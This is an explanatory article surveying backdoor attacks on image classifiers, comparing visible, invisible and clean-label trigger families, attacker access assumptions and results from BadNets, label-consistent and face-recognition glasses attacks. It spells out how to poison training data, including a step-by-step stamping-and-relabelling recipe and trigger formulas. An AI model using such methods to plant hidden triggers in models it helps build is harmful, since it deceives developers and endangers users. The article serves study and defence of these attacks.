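# Visible, Invisible and Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Image Classifiers, and the Attacker Access They Assume

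## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what might an attacker control?

A backdoor attack makes an image classifier output a class chosen by the attacker, called the target class, whenever an image contains a secret mark, called the trigger. The classifier still works normally on ordinary images. For example, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier might recognise ordinary stop signs correctly but label a stop sign with a small sunflower stuck on it as a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the idea in 2017 with BadNets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy, lists BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

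Researchers usually sort the attacks that followed into three families. A visible-trigger attack uses a mark that a person looking at the doctored training pictures would notice, while an invisible-trigger attack tries to hide the mark. In a clean-label attack, every doctored picture carries a label that looks right. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes this sequence as a trend in which "the capability restrictions on attackers are getting more and more stringent", and adds a fourth step, in which the attacker changes labels but no images. Whether the attacker has become weaker depends on which powers are counted, and an attacker may have more powers than the family names suggest.

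### How a classifier learns, and what it may learn instead

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes a picture $x$ and returns one class from a fixed list. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, often millions of numbers. From these and the pixels the network computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the output. To set the weights, developers gather a training set of $n$ pictures with labels, $(x_i, y_i)$, and choose a loss function $L$, a number that is large when the model does badly on a given pair. Training is then a search for the weights with the smallest average loss, which Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write as

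$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta).$$

The training program computes the loss on a few randomly chosen pictures, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. With the usual loss functions, pictures the model gets wrong change the weights more than pictures it already gets right, so a few difficult examples can have a large effect on the finished model.

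The formula does not specify what a cow or a stop sign is, so using any pixel pattern that predicts the label will lower the loss, whether or not a person would consider the pattern relevant. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One of their examples is a model that recognises cows on grass but misses them elsewhere, because grass had been a good predictor of "cow". Another is a pneumonia detector that learned to identify which hospital had taken an X-ray, partly from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it made fairly good predictions while learning little about pneumonia, and its performance dropped on scans from new hospitals.

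Ordinary testing does not expose such a rule. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures with stars only in the top right or bottom left corner and moons only in the other two. The network scored well on new pictures laid out the same way. When they moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

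A backdoor is a shortcut that somebody plants on purpose. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* gives the example of a model that may learn to associate clouds with the target class because every training picture taken on a cloudy day carries that label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes backdoors from natural shortcuts in statistical terms. The attacker distorts the sample to create a correlation between trigger and target class that does not exist in the world the data is supposed to represent. Testing fails to expose a natural shortcut, such as recognizing cows by grass, because the developer's test pictures of cows also contain grass and the shortcut helps the model classify them, whereas it fails to expose a backdoor because the test pictures normally lack the trigger.

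Tsipras and colleagues measured how far a model can come to depend on the trigger. They poisoned 300 pictures of cars, all correctly labelled, and followed the loss on them during training. With the trigger in place the loss was similar to that on clean pictures, and often much lower. When they took the trigger off the same pictures, the loss stayed high from beginning to end, which means the model was recognising the mark and had not learned the car. (They had deliberately altered those pictures to make the cars hard to classify, so the result need not hold as strongly for other attacks.)

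Before choosing a class, a classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, which is a point in feature space. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the trigger as shifting that point by a vector $d_x$, so that $\varphi(T(x)) = \varphi(x) + d_x$, where $T(x)$ is the picture with the trigger added. If the shift is large in the direction that raises the target class's score, the picture lands in a region where the model predicts the target class regardless of what the picture shows. Other patterns can push a picture into the same region, so triggers that the attacker never used may also activate the backdoor.

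### Definition and measurements

Let $T$ be the trigger function, which takes a picture and returns the same picture with the trigger added, and let $t$ be the target class. A classifier has a backdoor if, for pictures $x$ whose true class $y$ is not $t$,

$$f_\theta(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f_\theta(T(x)) = t.$$

In practice both hold for most pictures but not all. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) adds a comparison with a normal model for the same task, which should answer $y$ for both $x$ and $T(x)$. A pattern that also fools an untampered model is not evidence of a backdoor. The paper's definition uses a test $Bd(x)$ that equals 1 when a picture contains the trigger feature, however it got there, so the trigger can be something nobody has to add, such as a rare car colour. The feature has to be rare because the backdoor and the model's proper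 task require different answers on pictures that contain it, so a common feature would reduce ordinary performance.

Two numbers describe how well an attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model gets right, and attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures from other classes that it assigns to the target class:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f_\theta(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f_\theta(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t].$$

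The attacker wants a high success rate and a clean accuracy close to that of an untampered model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the success rate without the condition $y \neq t$, which excludes pictures that already belong to the target class. Under that definition, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10 percent on a test set with ten equal classes, because it correctly assigns a tenth of the pictures to the target class. A true success rate of 50 percent would be measured as 55 percent. The discrepancy is small for an attack that nearly always works and larger for a weak one.

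The third number, the poisoning rate, measures what the attacker put in. A poisoned sample is a training example whose image, label or both the attacker has altered or supplied. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define two rates, one over the whole training set and one over a single class $k$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{poisoned samples}}{\text{all training samples}}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{\text{poisoned samples labelled } k}{\text{all training samples labelled } k}.$$

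Papers often give a poisoning percentage without making clear whether it is a share of one class or of the whole training set. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "dog" and "airplane". Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images, exactly 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. An attacker who poisons 300 pictures of dogs has poisoned 300/5,000 = 6 percent of the class and 300/50,000 = 0.6 percent of the training set. The amounts that Tsipras and colleagues tried convert as follows.

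| Poisoned images | Share of the target class | Share of the whole training set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 300 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 10% |

Their paper gives 75 images as 1.5 percent in the main experiments, which is their share of a class, and as 0.15 percent in an appendix that reproduces BadNets, which is their share of the training set. The difference between the two percentages grows with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes of 500, so 300 poisoned images would still be 0.6 percent of the set but 60 percent of a class. Relabelling also enlarges the target class. If the attacker takes 300 pictures from other CIFAR-10 classes and labels them "dog", that class grows to 5,300 images, of which 5.7 percent are poisoned.

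### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained, unmodified model misclassifies it. The closest equivalent to a backdoor trigger is the universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that fools an unmodified model on many different pictures. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov regard backdoors as a weaker version of this attack because the attacker has to change both the model and the input. According to Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Backdoor Learning*, the advantage of a backdoor is that the attacker knows the trigger in advance. An adversarial attacker typically has to query the trained model many times to find a perturbation.

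Availability poisoning also corrupts training data, but it aims to make the model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually see the damage in their accuracy figures. Tsipras and colleagues add that such attacks tend to work only on simpler models, because a large network can memorise the bad examples and still do well on clean data. Li and colleagues trace backdoors to the same spare capacity, which lets a network learn the link between trigger and target class as well as its proper task.

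Targeted poisoning aims at specific test pictures that the attacker picks beforehand, such as one photograph of one person. It uses no trigger, and those pictures are left unaltered at test time. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, an attack built for specific pictures is not expected to carry over to others, even of the same class. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, can pick the victim picture later.

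A backdoor attacker needs to control both the training data and the test data if someone has to add the trigger to the image. If the trigger is something that already appears in photographs, such as clouds or a car's colour, the attacker doesn't need to control the test data, because the model will misclassify unaltered photographs that contain it. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that need control of both, which is too strong as a general rule.

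### From the first photograph to daily use

A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. The aim varies little among backdoor attacks, so their threat models differ mostly in access. Li and colleagues describe three ways a developer can give an attacker access. Using a third-party dataset exposes the training data. Training on a third-party platform also exposes the training schedule. Using a third-party model exposes the model itself as well, although a developer who receives its files, and not just online access, can still modify it afterwards. The attacker's powers grow from one case to the next, but each case combines several powers that an attacker could have separately.

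An attacker may control some of the images a developer collects for training. Guo and colleagues describe the simplest method, which is to post doctored pictures on the internet and wait for a developer to collect them. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe that the attacker loses this access if the developer takes the pictures with its own secure cameras.

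Labelling is a separate step, often done by other people. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also gives the poisoned samples labels that do not match the images. In a clean-label attack, the developer does the labelling, so the attacker has to work with correct labels. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* considers a company that collects its own images and pays an outside firm to label them. Someone inside that firm can mount a label-only attack but cannot alter an image or add a sample, which is the reverse of the clean-label attacker's access. *SCR*, a defence paper from November 2026, still uses the older arrangement, in which a malicious contributor can alter some images and, if the attack requires it, their labels.

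The attacker is also limited in how many samples they can poison. This limit is partly self-imposed, because too many wrong labels make a dataset look suspicious and lower the model's accuracy. Clean-label attackers who can only alter existing images of the target class also cannot poison more images than that class contains, which on CIFAR-10 is 10 percent of the training set.

All of these are poison-only attacks, in which the developer trains the model honestly on bad data. In a training-control attack, the attacker runs or modifies the training. A hired trainer can change the data, the loss function and every setting. Other attackers control less, and Li and colleagues mention an attack that only changes the order in which the model sees its training samples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov hid their attack in the code that computes the loss, the kind of code that developers copy from shared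 libraries. During training, this code makes copies of the pictures with the trigger added and includes a second loss term for them. The attacker can therefore alter the training without ever seeing the training data, the training run or the finished model.

An attacker with access to the weights after training, while they are being stored or distributed, can edit them directly. Inspecting the training data would not reveal these edits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) classes both these edits and tampering with the training procedure as supply-chain attacks, in contrast to data poisoning, which affects the model only indirectly. Li and colleagues report an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that flipped only 84 bits out of the 88 million in its weights, and Abbasi and colleagues describe later attacks that need to flip only one.

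At any of these stages, an attacker may or may not know the training pictures, the model's architecture and the training method. An attacker without the victim's model can train or download a surrogate model and use it to prepare the poisoned samples. Tsipras and colleagues did so, although they generally assumed an attacker who knew the architecture and training procedure. In *Checkerboard* (2026), the attacker designs the trigger before seeing any training images, but then uses the complete target class to place it. Papers differ in how they use the labels white-box and black-box for attacker knowledge. For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the whole system and a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it. Li and colleagues use the terms only for whether the attacker knows the training set. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* calls its method black-box because the attacker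 does not know the model's structure, but that attacker scores and ranks every picture in the training set, which makes the attack white-box in Li and colleagues' sense.

Finally, once the model is in use, most attackers still have to get the trigger into the picture. Some edit the image file. Others put a real object in front of the camera, so the trigger has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. The trigger may not need to be as faint at this stage as it was in the training data, since the person who inspected the dataset may never see the picture that activates the backdoor. Tsipras and colleagues therefore trained models on a faint trigger and tested them with both that trigger and a fully visible one. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* instead limits the size of the change at test time, so that the altered picture also looks normal at a glance. An attacker who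 cannot alter the image or the scene has to rely on a naturally occurring feature as the trigger, and find or wait for a picture that contains it.

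## How are the attacks sorted into visible, invisible and clean-label?

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, a March 2024 paper from Zhejiang University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, describes the three families in the order they appeared and links each to a level of attacker access.

### Four kinds of attack and the access behind them

The first attack is BadNets, which uses a visible trigger. The paper describes a developer who has outsourced training to the attacker, who "can manipulate the training freely". The attacker picks random training images, adds a mark such as a pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, labels them as the target class and trains the model on them along with the ordinary images. Later visible-trigger attacks made the backdoor harder to detect or more flexible to activate, but according to the paper, none of them restricted what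 the attacker could do to the training data.

A developer who trains the model in-house can look through the training images, so an attacker who only supplies data cannot rely on an obvious mark. According to the paper, this is why attacks moved to invisible triggers, starting with a 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues that blends the trigger into the image at low strength. The attacker in this family no longer controls training and can only change images in ways the eye misses, but can still assign any label.

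Those labels may give the attack away. A picture of a frog labelled "truck" looks mislabelled even if the trigger is invisible. Clean-label attackers avoid this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class, so they give up control of the labels. The paper credits Turner, Tsipras and Mądry's *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* with the first attack of this kind, while *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) credits a different 2019 paper, by Barni and colleagues. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* adds that clean-label attacks need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often than attacks in which the attacker can choose any label, and considers this reasonable given how little a clean-label attacker can do.

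All of these attackers have to alter training images, which is impossible if the developer collects the images and lets no one else change them. The paper's own label-only attack is meant for this case. Its attacker is a dishonest labeller who can change a small fraction of the labels and nothing else.

The paper concludes from this sequence that the restrictions on attackers are becoming "more and more stringent". Each kind of attack survives a precaution that would have stopped the one before it. Training in-house and looking through the images would stop BadNets, but an invisible trigger gets past both. Comparing the images with their labels would expose the relabelled images of an invisible-trigger attack, but not those of a clean-label attack. Collecting the images oneself would shut out the clean-label attacker, but not a dishonest labeller. If the argument is right, developers who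 thought one of these precautions made them safe are still exposed. The paper makes this point about outsourced labelling, which it says companies widely regard as secure.

### What other classifications sort by

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* attributes its categories to three earlier surveys. Two of these, Li and colleagues' *Backdoor Learning* and the overview by Guo and colleagues, do not order the attacks from the strongest attacker to the weakest.

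*Backdoor Learning* sorts attacks by their properties, and its introduction contrasts this approach with surveys that classified attacks "simply by the adversary capabilities". Visibility is one property among several. Others are whether the attacker optimised the trigger or drew it by hand, and whether every poisoned image carries the same trigger. The survey defines visibility with a test $D(x')$, which equals 1 if a person or a program can recognise the poisoned image $x'$ as malicious and 0 if not. With $y$ for the image's true class and $t$ for the target class, its categories are

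$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{visible:}\quad & D(x') = 1,\\
\text{invisible, with a wrong label:}\quad & D(x') = 0 \ \text{ and } \ t \neq y,\\
\text{invisible, clean-label:}\quad & D(x') = 0 \ \text{ and } \ t = y.
\end{aligned}
$$

Clean-label attacks are therefore a subclass of invisible attacks. According to the survey, hiding the trigger still leaves the label visibly wrong, so a careful attacker has to correct the label too. But the definitions divide attacks by label only when the trigger is invisible, so an attack that puts an obvious mark on correctly labelled images counts as visible, not clean-label.

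These categories are also a poor guide to the access an attacker needs. The survey's discussion of clean-label attacks includes one that only changes the order of the training samples. That attacker changes no image or label but must control part of the training procedure, which a clean-label attacker in the March 2024 paper's sense cannot do. The two works also differ on BadNets. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* assumes that the BadNets attacker controls training, whereas Li and colleagues hold that the attack is possible in all three of their access scenarios, including the one where the attacker only supplies a dataset.

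Guo and colleagues first classify attacks by the attacker's access. Under what they call full control, the attacker trains the model, and its recipient can examine only the model and its later inputs. Under partial control, the attacker can interfere with data collection and perhaps with labelling, but an honest trainer can also inspect the training set. They then divide the attacks by label, into "corrupted-label" (dirty-label) and clean-label attacks.

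In their scheme, the attack must be invisible when somebody may inspect the training data. Wrong labels are a problem for the same reason, since an inspector could usually spot them too. To avoid detection, an attacker may use a faint trigger, correct labels or both. They allow one exception: wrong labels may go unnoticed under partial control if the poisoned samples are a very small share of the training set. Because this scheme sorts attacks by label first, methods for making a trigger fainter, such as blending, appear as a subdivision of dirty-label attacks. *Backdoor Learning* sorts attacks by visibility first and uses labels to subdivide the invisible ones.

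In *Deep Learning Backdoors*, Li and colleagues treat hidden triggers and clean labels as separate ways to make an attack stealthy, with neither nested inside the other. They wrote in 2020 that a perfect combination of both "still remains elusive". They separately classify attacks by access, as white-box, grey-box or black-box. BadNets is white-box because its attacker has full access to the model and the training set. Chen and colleagues' attack is grey-box because its attacker only adds a small number of poisoned samples. The black-box category includes the attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, whose attacker sees neither the data nor the model but writes part of the training code. Although black-box attackers have the least knowledge, this one can change the training procedure, which the grey-box attacker cannot do.

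The September 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues classifies each attack along several dimensions, including the stage at which the attacker plants the backdoor, the type of trigger and the labelling strategy, rather than using a single ordering. One attack can appear under several headings. This scheme can describe any combination of trigger and label, but its trigger types overlap in practice. The attack by Turner and colleagues uses a small black-and-white pattern in the corners of the picture as its trigger, yet the survey discusses it under blended triggers, semantic triggers (natural features such as a pair of glasses) and triggers that transform the whole image.

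The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST (2025) has no division by visibility. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Five of its six capabilities are things an attacker can do:

- control training data
- control the model
- control test data
- control source code
- send queries to the finished model.

The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels of the poisoned samples. In this taxonomy, a clean-label backdoor attack is an ordinary backdoor attack with that restriction. NIST considers it more realistic than the ordinary kind, but notes that it typically needs more poisoned samples.

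NIST's taxonomy has no matching "image limit" for an attacker who can change labels but not images, although the 2025 edition appeared a year after *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*. The taxonomy does cover label flipping, in which an attacker supplies wrong labels, but only as a way to reduce a model's overall accuracy or make it misclassify particular samples. Its definition of a backdoor attack requires the attacker to add a pattern to both the poisoned samples and the test samples, and a label-only attacker cannot add one to the poisoned samples. NIST describes Chen and colleagues' blending attack as concurrent with BadNets. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* presents its four kinds of attack in order of appearance, but by NIST's account visible and invisible triggers appeared together in 2017.

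Recent papers tend to describe the trigger and the labels separately. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) divides triggers into patches, blended patterns and patterns that change with the image, and separately divides attacks into dirty-label and clean-label. *Checkerboard* calls the division by label standard. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists visibility as one of six properties of a backdoor, but not labels.

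### Visibility and label correctness are independent

A clean-label attack can have a visible or an invisible trigger, and so can an attack that mislabels its poisoned images. Researchers have built attacks of all four kinds.

| | Labels do not match the images | Labels look correct |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | BadNets | Label-consistent attack with its original trigger |
| Invisible trigger | Least-significant-bit attack | Checkerboard |

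*Backdoor Learning*'s definitions omit the combination at the top right, a visible trigger with correct labels. Turner and colleagues call an attack label-consistent if all its poisoned samples appear correctly labelled to a person, which doesn't require the trigger to be invisible. In their first experiments, they made images of the target class harder to recognise and added the BadNets trigger at full strength, a black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels that they describe as clearly visible and unnatural. With 75 poisoned images, 1.5 percent of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50 percent for half of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

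They made the trigger fainter only afterwards, as a separate step. Instead of replacing the pixels in the corner, they added a fixed amount to those under the white squares of the pattern and subtracted it from those under the black squares. For a pixel value $x$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a chosen amplitude $a$, the new value is

$$x' = \min(255, \max(0, x \pm a)).$$

An amplitude $a$ of 255 gives the original black-and-white pattern, while at 16 the pattern is much harder to see. Lowering $a$ moves the attack from the top right of the table to the bottom right without changing any labels.

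*Checkerboard* is a recent example from the bottom right. On CIFAR-10, its trigger changes each pixel value by at most 10 on the same scale, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Guo and colleagues describe an attack that belongs at the bottom left. Its trigger replaces the lowest of the eight binary digits that store each pixel value, which changes the value by at most 1, far too little to see, but the attacker still relabels the images as the target class. An inspector could find this attack by comparing images with labels, but would miss it by looking only for strange marks. The attack at the top right has a visible trigger and correct labels, so an inspector could find it by looking for strange marks but would miss it by only comparing images with labels.

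The borders between the categories are a matter of judgement. Turner and colleagues tried pattern amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255, and there is no exact value at which people stop noticing the pattern. Label correctness is also a matter of degree. The more they altered the images to make them harder to classify, the less plausible the labels became, so they limited the changes enough that every image they inspected still matched its label.

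A trigger may also be hidden in the training images but visible when the attacker uses it on the trained model. *Deep Learning Backdoors* gives the example of a clean-label attack by Saha and colleagues. The table sorts attacks by their training images, so this one belongs at the bottom right.

"Visible" and "invisible" describe the trigger and "clean-label" describes the labels, so the classes overlap, and every clean-label attack is also either visible or invisible. A label-only attack uses wrong labels but adds no trigger to the training images, so it would need a third row for unaltered images. The other cell in that row, for correct labels, would hold the attack that changes only the order of the training samples.

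## How does a visible trigger plant a backdoor?

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, consider a user who lacks the computing power to train a large network and pays a trainer to do it. The user chooses the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the network's layers, and the trainer returns a set of weights $\theta'$. Because the user does not fully trust the trainer, they test the model on a set of images $D_{\text{valid}}$ that the trainer has never seen. They accept it only if its accuracy reaches some minimum $a^*$:

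$$\text{accuracy}(f_{\theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \ge a^*.$$

The minimum might come from a contract, from experience or from a simpler model that the user trained in-house.

A malicious trainer can add images to the training set, change labels, adjust settings such as the learning rate, or even write the weights by hand. The only limits are the architecture and the validation test. With a free choice of architecture, the trainer could add a second network that looks only for the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the normal answer whenever the trigger is present. But the user would notice the extra parts, so a single set of weights has to classify ordinary images and also detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues find such weights by training the requested network on doctored data:

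1. Copy a random selection of the training images.
2. Stamp the trigger on the copies.
3. Label the copies as the target class.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the network.

The original images stay in the training set with their correct labels, so the same handwritten 7 may appear twice, once labeled "7" and once with the trigger, labeled "3". Since the trigger is the only difference between the two images, a network that doesn't detect it must fail to match one of the labels. Training reduces the loss by making the output depend on the trigger.

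### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect patterns, followed by two fully connected layers, which turn the results into a score for each digit. Without a backdoor, it classified 99.5 percent of test images correctly. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so none of them would activate the backdoor by accident.

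*BadNets* tests the single-pixel trigger with a separate attack for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, for example to make the network read triggered 1s as 5s. The 2019 journal version, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reports error rates on clean images of 0.45 to 0.67 percent for the backdoored networks, against 0.5 percent for the honest network. The backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09 percent of triggered images of the chosen digit.

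A harder version of the attack made the network classify every triggered digit as the next one up, so it still had to recognise the digit before giving the wrong answer. This also worked, with an average error of 0.48 percent on clean images and 0.56 percent on triggered ones, where the attacker's label counted as correct. When Gu and colleagues examined the first layer of these networks, they found filters that appeared dedicated to detecting the trigger.

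They also varied the share of poisoned images in the training set between 10 and 50 percent. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but increased the error on clean images, and 10 percent was enough for the attack to succeed. In some runs, training did not converge until they changed settings such as the step size. Changing these settings requires control over training, which an attacker who only supplies data does not have.

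### Stop signs and a Post-it note

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and Faster R-CNN, a network that locates objects in a photograph and then classifies them. The network sorted the signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The dataset records each sign's position, so they could scale the trigger to fit but could not tilt it to match the sign's angle. They labelled the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

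| Trigger used in training | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the average clean accuracy as comparable to that of the honestly trained model, but accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 3.6 to 12 points. A user who checked each class separately might have rejected the model backdoored with the bomb trigger.

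In another version, the yellow square made the network assign signs to a random wrong class, and accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3 percent. The same square lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor from 90 to 82 percent, probably because it covers part of the sign. The backdoor therefore caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This was the first demonstration of a backdoor on a physical traffic sign, but one photograph is weak evidence of how often the attack would work from a moving car.

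The traffic-sign networks had no obvious trigger filters like those in the digit networks. Gu and colleagues suggest this is partly because signs and their triggers appear at many sizes and angles. But they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present.

### Retraining weakens the backdoor but does not remove it

Many developers download a trained network and adapt it to their own task, a practice known as transfer learning. To test whether a backdoor would survive this, Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. As is common, they kept the convolutional layers and trained new fully connected layers from scratch. The neurons that detect the trigger are in the unchanged convolutional layers, and they still responded to Swedish signs with the trigger.

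The network retrained from the backdoored US model classified 74.9 percent of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6 percent of triggered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. For a network retrained from a US model without a backdoor, accuracy fell from 72.7 to 70.2 percent, a drop of 2.5 points. The attack was weaker than the one on US signs because the trigger only made errors more common and did not produce a class of the attacker's choice.

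The attacker can strengthen the effect before releasing the US model by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1 percent, about 25 points below the honestly trained network's. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 percent, which could make the user suspicious. This step requires editing the weights directly, so an attacker who can only poison the data cannot do it.

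### Supplying data is enough

Apart from the changed training settings and the strengthened weights, Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by altering the training set, so an attacker who never touches the training procedure might be able to do the same. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by poisoning a few random images in the same way and training a standard network without tampering with the training procedure. About 75 poisoned images, or 0.15 percent of the training set, were enough for a very effective attack. The smallest share in the *BadNets* digit experiments was more than 60 times as large, but Tsipras and colleagues point out that *BadNets* assumed an attacker who trains the model and did not closely study how few poisoned samples were needed.

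The result supports the claim in *Backdoor Learning* that a BadNets attacker only needs to supply data, rather than the assumption in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* that the attacker controls training. Gu and colleagues did describe an attacker who controls training, but their method does not require that control.

Visible triggers also work on models that aren't deep networks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) put a white three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. They poisoned 5, 10 or 20 percent of a training set of 8,000 images and trained three older, simpler kinds of classifier. The attack success rate was between 96.7 and 100 percent in every case, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points.

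One of these classifiers, logistic regression, is simple enough to show exactly how the backdoor works. It computes the score of class $c$ by multiplying each pixel value $x_j$ by a weight and adding up the results:

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}\,x_j.$$

If the corner is normally black (0) and the trigger turns it white (1), the trigger changes the score by

$$s_c(T(x)) - s_c(x) = \sum_{j \in \text{square}} w_{c,j},$$

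which is the same amount for every image. The backdoor works if this amount is so much larger for the target class than for the others that it outweighs the evidence from the rest of the picture. On MNIST the corner pixels say nothing about which digit the image shows, so training can give them large weights without affecting clean accuracy.

But a visible patch does not always work. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored models with different triggers, poisoning between 0.5 and 2 percent of the training set. They started from pre-trained networks and, in most cases, retrained only the last layer and a few related settings. The size of the patch mattered more than the number of poisoned images. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 1 percent poisoning, widening the patch from 6 to 8 percent of the image's width raised the success rate from 40 percent to over 90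 percent. The effects of position and colour depended on the dataset. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST image did little, since the corner is already black. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, patches mostly failed in the corners but worked in the middle.

These results are compatible with the 75-image attack. Tsipras and colleagues used a pattern 3 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image, or 9.4 percent of the width, which is proportionally larger than any patch that Abad and colleagues tried. Tsipras and colleagues also trained every layer, so the network could develop new filters for the trigger. When Abad and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the older network AlexNet, the attack success rate was close to zero, but it rose when they retrained more layers. They conclude that the attack is more effective on models trained from scratch or with many trainable layers.

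### Glasses and other real objects

If the trigger is something a person can wear or stick on an object, the attacker doesn't have to edit the image file at test time. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied such triggers for face recognition, along with fainter ones blended into the image. They assumed an attacker who doesn't know the model or its training images and can only add a few samples to the training data, as a dishonest employee might do to a company's badge system.

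In their Accessory Injection attack, the attacker pastes a picture of glasses onto photographs of faces and labels them all as the person the attacker wants to impersonate. If $k$ is the picture of the glasses and $R$ is the set of its transparent pixels, the poisoned image is

$$T(x)_{i,j} = \begin{cases} k_{i,j} & \text{if } (i,j) \notin R,\\ x_{i,j} & \text{if } (i,j) \in R. \end{cases}$$

The dataset contained about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With medium-sized purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate of over 90 percent, even though Chen and colleagues counted only predictions that gave the target person a probability above 0.85. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5 and 98 percent, and the other glasses they tried never activated the backdoor. The 57 samples are only about 0.01 percent of the dataset, but if the target person had an average number of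 photographs, they would be about 11 percent of the images with that person's label. When Chen and colleagues instead attacked a pre-trained network and retrained only its last layer, they needed 230 samples to pass 90 percent, which fits the pattern Abad and colleagues found.

They also tested real glasses on five friends, photographing each from five angles in sunglasses and in reading glasses. For each test they poisoned the training set with photographs of the other four people and with digitally edited images, so the model had never seen the tested person's face. With the glasses pasted in at full strength, 20 to 40 poisoned samples were enough for some people, but for one person in reading glasses the attack worked in only 40 percent of the photographs even after 200 samples.

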